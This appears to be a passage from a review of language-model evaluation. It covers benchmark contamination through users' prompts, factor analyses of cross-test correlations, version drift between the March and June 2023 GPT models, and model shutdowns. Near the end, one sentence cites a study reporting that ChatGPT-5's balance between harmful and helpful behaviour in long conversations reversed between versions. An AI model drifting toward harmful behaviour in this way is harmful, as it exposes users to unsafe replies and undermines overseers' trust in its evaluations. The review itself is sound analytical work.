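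Balloccu and colleagues estimate that the 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets, and exposed over half of those datasets almost completely. The test sets of CoNLL-2003, SAMSum, LogiQA 2.0 and AR-LSAT were among the most exposed, as were all six datasets that Wei and colleagues used for ChatIE. Less than 5% of the CNN/DailyMail test set went through the website, and the same is true of the WMT translation tests from 2020 and 2022.

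The total is rough, because Balloccu and colleagues assumed that researchers had entered a whole dataset unless a paper mentioned a sample. Most of the prompts probably lacked the right answers, though some included them. Balloccu and colleagues argue that even a test item without its answer is useful for training, since it comes with an instruction that explains the task.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company trained its models on any of these conversations. It released text-davinci-003 and its predecessors before almost all of the conversations took place, so the leak could matter only for later versions. Wei and colleagues' results show no quick benefit, since ChatIE's scores rose on three of the six datasets and fell on the other three between February and March 2023, although a few weeks may be too short for any effect.

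### What detection methods miss

Researchers usually check whether a closed model has seen a test by seeing if it can reproduce the test items. Balloccu and colleagues say that failing to reproduce them is weak evidence that the model hasn't seen them, because some developers add filters that stop a model from repeating its training text, and a model can benefit from an example without memorising it word for word.

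Li and Flanigan's tables give a rough estimate of how much such checks miss. Their keyword search found examples of two tasks in Alpaca's data and four in Vicuna's. Asking the models to produce examples revealed only two of these six cases, both in Vicuna.

In their 2025 paper on DivLogicEval, Chung and colleagues applied a related check to GPT-3.5. They had the model predict the text of a wrong answer option, and its prediction matched the original exactly for 0.2% of the questions. They concluded that their test was uncontaminated. This is plausible because they had only recently written the questions, but a low match rate alone would not show that an older test was uncontaminated.

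Their second experiment suggests a way to protect a test in advance. The sentences in DivLogicEval come from two public datasets, SNLI and MNLI. When the researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on both, its accuracy rose from 41.1% to 53.8% on SNLI but only from 26.9% to 28.1% on DivLogicEval, which could be chance.

Testing models on material newer than they are is safer still, as Goyal and colleagues did with news articles and WMT does every year with texts to translate. But new material may differ from old in other ways, as the newer civil service questions probably did.

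For closed models, only the developer knows which datasets the training data contained and whether it included users' conversations. Li and Flanigan even had to rely on OpenAI for the training-data end dates used in their comparison. Brown and colleagues could search GPT-3's training text, but a bug still left parts of several tests in it, and they had to estimate the effect afterwards. Outsiders can show that a model solves new problems, as gpt-3.5-turbo did on GSM1k, but they cannot show that it was never trained on the task.

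## Whether scores carry over to other tasks and models

Suppose a model does well on law exams, and someone wants to know if it will also be good at extracting names, or if its successor will be. It is easy to mix up three questions here:

- Are models that are better at one task usually better at others?
- Is one model about equally good at different tasks?
- Does a finding about one model hold for its successor?

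There is good evidence that models that are strong on some tests tend to be strong on many others, but hardly any of it comes from extraction or translation. A strong model can still be better at some tasks than at others. Some results also changed completely between two versions of the same model released three months apart.

### The same ranking with very different scores

In this made-up table, the same model comes first on every task:

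| Model | Exam questions (accuracy) | Finding names (F1) | Finding relations (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 45 | 5 |
| B | 75 | 55 | 12 |
| C | 90 | 65 | 19 |

The exam scores are enough to rank the three models correctly on the other two tasks. But model C, which scores 90% on exams, is still poor at relation extraction. The correlation between any two columns is 1, the highest possible value, because correlation measures only whether scores rise and fall together. It would still be 1 if every score in the last column were halved.

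Accuracy and F1 are also different units, so comparing a model's performance on two tasks requires an outside reference, such as the best fine-tuned system for each. Compared this way, the GPT-3 family was very uneven. Translators rated text-davinci-003 about level with the best specialised systems for most widely used languages, but it trailed the best fine-tuned system by 41 points at finding names.

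### What factor analysis does

A table of 80 models and 100 tests is too large to read by eye, so researchers look for a few numbers per model that reproduce most of it. They usually start by putting all the tests on a common scale, subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the differences in level between tests, so the later analysis cannot show whether a model is equally good at all of them.

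Principal component analysis then finds a weight for each test such that the weighted sum of a model's scores varies as much as possible from model to model. That sum is the first component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the made-up table, the first component accounts for 100% of the variance. If *T* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another,

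share of the first component = (1 + (*T* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *T*

With many tests, the share of variance that one component explains is close to the average correlation between the tests, *r*. "One component explains 79% of the variance" therefore mostly means that the average correlation is about 0.8.

Factor analysis is similar, but it divides each score into a shared part and a part specific to the test:

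score = loading × factor + specific part

A test's loading is the strength of its link to a factor, and there can be several factors. Factor analysis covers only what the tests have in common, while principal components also include some of what is specific to each test, so percentages from the two methods are not strictly comparable. With both methods, researchers choose names for the factors by looking at which tests have high loadings.

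### Early results with GPT-3-family models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed published HELM scores for 29 models on 27 tasks. The models included davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variance:

| Factor | Share of variance (%) | Typical tasks | Correlation with model size (log) | Correlation with instruction tuning |
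|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 33 | Questions about a passage, news summaries | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Language modelling | 31 | Predicting the next token | 0.49 | −0.50 |
| Reasoning | 17 | School arithmetic, pattern puzzles | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning and worse at plain text prediction. Burnell and colleagues concluded that improving one ability may impair another. This is plausible, but the models also differed in many other ways.

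The evidence for a separate reasoning factor is weaker than the table suggests. text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 scored 3.6 and 3.1 on it, and the next model scored 1.0. Going by the published factor scores, those two models account for nearly four fifths of the variance in reasoning. The factor may only reflect whatever set OpenAI's two best models apart from the other 27. The statistical fit was also poor (a comparative fit index of 0.70, where researchers usually want at least 0.9). Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that copes better with small samples and got nearly the same three groups, but they used the same 29 models.

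The LSAT task was an exception in that second analysis, which assigned it to no factor. Even ChatGPT did no better than chance on the LSAT's logic games, and if nearly every model is guessing, the scores are mostly noise and won't correlate with scores on other tasks.

Burnell and colleagues suggested that such factors could predict scores on new tasks, but they didn't try it. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did. They used 77 open models without instruction tuning and eight tests, which covered general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, school arithmetic, programming and pronoun puzzles in several languages. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. The prediction worked like this:

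1. They split the models into 47 that had used relatively little computing power in training and 30 that had used more.
2. From the weaker models, they calculated three components, *S*₁ to *S*₃, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the accuracy on a further task: accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*₁*S*₁ + *b*₂*S*₂ + *b*₃*S*₃)).
3. They used the curve to predict the accuracy of the stronger models.

The further tasks included three-digit subtraction, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, abilities that other researchers had described as appearing suddenly in large models. Ruan and colleagues predicted the stronger models' scores well, and far better than from computing power alone. They published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, again with good results. This is better evidence than a high percentage of explained variance, because the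 predictions could have turned out wrong. Their prediction of how GPT-4 would do as an agent (a program that carries out tasks in many steps) is less well supported, since the test covered only one or two top models.

Fitting the curve requires other models' scores on the target task, so the method can't use exam scores to predict a model's F1 on names until someone has tested a fair number of models on names.

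### Current models

The pattern holds for models of 2025 and 2026. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 tests, though only 23% of the possible scores existed. gpt-3.5-turbo was in the collection, among the five weakest models on the main component. They predicted missing scores with

predicted score = overall average + model's offset + test's offset + correction from two factors

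calculated on a transformed scale that spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. The test's offset captures how hard the test is, which correlations ignore.

With half of each model's known scores hidden, the predictions had a median error of 4.6 points. In a harder trial, predictions for 27 newer models used only data from before each model's release and five of its own scores, and the median error was 4.8 points. Four fifths of the scores came from the models' own developers, who run tests in different ways, and these differences alone can shift a score by more than 5 points. The typical prediction is therefore about as accurate as the data allow.

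Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report that two factors explain over 90% of the variance. That figure is less impressive because it comes from small blocks of the table with no missing scores, such as one covering 13 tests and six models. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so two factors would explain at least 40% whatever the scores were.

Several other analyses agree on one dominant factor:

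- Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used 96 model configurations (a model at a given reasoning setting) and 12 tests. The average rank correlation was 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor with 75% of the variance, from 156 models and 10 tests.
- The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 tests. It was 0.79 for tests of the same category and 0.68 for tests of different ones, so crossing into another category cost surprisingly little.

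Zhu also predicted scores on each of four tests of professional or agentic work from the other 11. A plain average of those 11 scores accounted for 77% of the variation, nearly as much as the 81% that three factors accounted for. With another kind of prediction program, the average did better than the three factors.

### Big differences between models inflate the correlations

A tiny model from 2020 will score lower than a large one from 2026 on almost any test. If a set of models includes both, scores on all the tests will correlate, even if models of the same size and age have quite different strengths. Epoch AI says this partly explains some of the high correlations it found.

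Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for model size. According to Zhu, the average correlation in Kearns's data fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once the effect of size was removed. Developers rarely publish the size of current models, so Zhu used release dates instead, which accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no drop.

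Among closely related models, those that score higher on one task can score lower on another. In Ye and colleagues' zero-shot results for four GPT-3.5 models, the correlation between scores on inference (MNLI) and finding names (CoNLL-2003) is about −0.8. Four models are far too few for a general conclusion, but the result is a reason for caution. Scores on one task help to tell a weak model from a strong one, but are much less helpful for choosing between two versions from the same developer, which is the choice that users of the GPT-3 family usually had.

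### Translation and extraction are missing from the data

None of the four larger analyses gives translation or extraction a place of its own:

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Summarisation | Translation, or extraction of names and relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Two news datasets | None |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | None | None |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | No category for it | No category for it |
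| Zhu | 96 | 12 | None | None |

Even the summarisation data are of limited use, because HELM scores summaries mainly with a form of ROUGE. The finding that news summarisation groups with reading comprehension may therefore not hold when readers judge the quality of the summaries.

Scores on tasks tied to a supplied document may follow the general factor less closely. Among the five tests with the weakest links to it, Zeng and Papailiopoulos list OmniDocBench, which involves converting document pages into structured text, and FACTS Grounding, which checks whether answers stick to a given document. Of the tests they name, these two are the closest to extraction and faithful summarisation. This evidence is weak, since the five also include a very hard mathematics test, and all 133 tests had at least some positive link to the factor.

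Extraction and translation scores probably correlate at least somewhat with scores on the other tests, since GPT-4 was better than gpt-3.5-turbo at nearly everything, including extracting names and relations. But nobody has measured the correlation across many models, and the uneven results across GPT-3-family models suggest that it could be below 0.7 or 0.8.

### The same tests in March and June 2023

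Whether a finding survives an update is a separate matter. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, ran the same prompts on the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to tell prime numbers from composite ones (numbers with smaller factors). Another was to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits leads to 1, as with 13: 1 + 9 = 10, and 1 + 0 = 1. These are some of the results, in per cent:

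| Test | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 49.6 | 76.2 | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Counting happy numbers | 30.6 | 48.2 | 83.6 | 35.2 |
| Programs that pass as written | 22 | 2 | 52 | 10 |
| Same programs without the surrounding text | 46 | 48 | 52 | 70 |

The prompts for the two number tasks included an instruction to reason step by step. In March, GPT-4's answers on primes included the reasoning and averaged 638 characters. In June they omitted it and averaged about four characters, nearly always the equivalent of "composite". The instruction raised GPT-4's score on primes by 24 points in March and made no difference in June. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In March its answers tended to start with "No" and give the reasoning afterwards, so the initial answer could be wrong even when the reasoning reached the correct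 one. In June the reasoning came first, and the instruction raised the score by 16 points.

The fall in working programs was mostly due to formatting. The prompt asked for code only, but the June versions put formatting marks around the code, so the testing website rejected it. When the extra text was removed, GPT-4's June programs passed more often than its March ones, although with only 50 problems the improvement could be luck.

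Many individual answers can also change while the average score moves little. GPT-4's score on a medical exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy moved by less than a percentage point, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Some of this change is random. When Chen and colleagues ran an opinion survey twice on the same version of GPT-3.5, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions.

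Not every study found changes this large. Chen and colleagues report that most of the shifts in *ChatLog* (2023), which followed ChatGPT over several months, were under 5%. One exception was the SQuAD reading test, where F1 fell from 58.1 in March 2023 to 48.2 in April. *ChatLog* suggests that an update made the model forget something, but answering in longer sentences would also lower F1.

### Changed behaviour or lost ability?

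In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that Chen and colleagues' paper showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of capability that many people took it to prove. They argued that a model gets its capabilities from the first stage of training, which is very expensive and which developers do not repeat. Later fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it can bring out or suppress a capability. Behaviour should therefore change a lot between versions even though capability changes little.

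Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the test. The paper's first version used 500 numbers, all of them prime. When they tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers without small factors, the March version nearly always called them prime and the June version nearly always called them composite. The original test therefore gave a high score to a model that nearly always answered "prime" and a low score to one that nearly always answered "composite", whether or not either could tell the difference.

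Chen and colleagues then added 500 random composite numbers, and the table above gives the revised scores. GPT-4 scored 84% in March, but a model could score about the same by calling every number that ends in an even digit or a 5 composite and everything else prime. About two thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 end in those digits. The match may be a coincidence, but the score is weak evidence that GPT-4 could test for primes. Chen and colleagues saw correct reasoning in GPT-4's answer about the number 19,997. Narayanan and Kapoor quoted the same answer and pointed out that GPT-4 had listed all the possible factors and then declared that none fitted, without showing any division.

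The happy-number results are better evidence, because giving the same answer every time cannot explain a score of 83.6%. They also support Narayanan and Kapoor's reply. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, GPT-4 scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June, so it had not become worse at answering directly. It had stopped writing out the steps. A prompt that got the June version to write them out again would have settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor said in a talk that October that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the capability, but their written reply gave no score from such a prompt. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse overall.

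The distinction is sound, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it does not help someone whose program has stopped working. A low zero-shot score may reflect only the prompt, and the next round of fine-tuning may lower a high one.

The problem also affects models released after 2023. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider can release a new version under an existing model name.

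### Withdrawn models

Researchers can no longer rerun any of the original tests through OpenAI's ordinary service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives these shutdown dates:

| Model | Shutdown |
|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 23 March 2023, also listed under 4 January 2024 |
| davinci, text-davinci-001, 002 and 003 | 4 January 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, versions of March and June 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
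| gpt-3.5-turbo, version of November 2023 | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, last version | 23 October 2026 |

By November 2026, OpenAI no longer listed gpt-3.5-turbo among the models awaiting shutdown, which is consistent with it having been shut down on schedule. The two GPT-4 versions that Chen and colleagues tested were due to be shut down on 26 March and 23 October 2026.

OpenAI gave only three days' notice before ending code-davinci-002, but the double entry suggests that some users kept access for longer. Existing Azure customers could use text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and code-davinci-002 until 14 June 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*. OpenAI now says that developers may sometimes be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a shutdown, but few academic groups could rely on that.

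OpenAI directed users of davinci to davinci-002 and users of the text-davinci models to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. These substitutes are different models, so they do not help with replication. Both had a shutdown date of 28 September 2026.

When a model is no longer available, others can still rescore its replies if the researchers published them. Chen and colleagues released all their prompts and replies, and Narayanan and Kapoor thanked them for making the work so easy to reproduce. The factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues uses stored HELM scores, so anyone can redo it even though the OpenAI models it covers are gone. Repeating an experiment on a current model tests whether the finding is general, but not whether the original result was right.

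Once a model is retired, researchers can no longer test it on new inputs. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor exposed the flaw in the prime-number test within weeks because the March version was still running and they could give it composite numbers. Nobody can check an odd result from text-davinci-003 this way today. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem, since anyone who keeps a copy can run it again.

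### Findings that should outlast a model

Exact scores and best prompts go out of date soonest, because both depend on fine-tuning, which developers repeat often. Asking GPT-4 to reason raised its score by 24 points at first, but not at all three months later, so a prompt that worked best on text-davinci-002 is at most a first guess for a later model. Lists of typical errors are also at most a first guess, since many individual answers changed even though the average score hardly did.

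Reported failures go out of date sooner than successes, because a better model or prompt can overturn them. A success on new material shows that a model can do the task from an instruction alone, and later results can't change that. But it doesn't guarantee that a particular successor will also succeed, especially a cheaper one, as gpt-3.5-turbo's results on names showed.

Findings about the tests themselves should hold for as long as people use the tests. For example, XSum's reference summaries contain details that the articles lack, whichever model is tested. Findings about how well an automatic score such as ROUGE ranks models are less durable, because they depend on which models are ranked.

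A finding is also more likely to carry over to other models if the reason for it does not depend on the model. Under exact matching, any system will score lower on extracting relations than on extracting names, because each triple contains two names that must both match. Nobody has such an explanation for why gpt-3.5-turbo was worse than text-davinci-003 at translating into Russian, so there is no reason to expect the same weakness in other models.

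Where no such reason is available, the next best evidence is that a result repeats across developers and years. Positive correlations between tests do repeat, appearing in data from 2023, 2024 and 2026 with largely different models and tests. But the number of underlying abilities varies between analyses. Those above found one, two or three, and Zhu mentions another that found eight under a more permissive rule for counting factors. The claim that language models have a separate "reasoning" ability, for instance, still depends on which models, tests and counting rule a researcher chooses.
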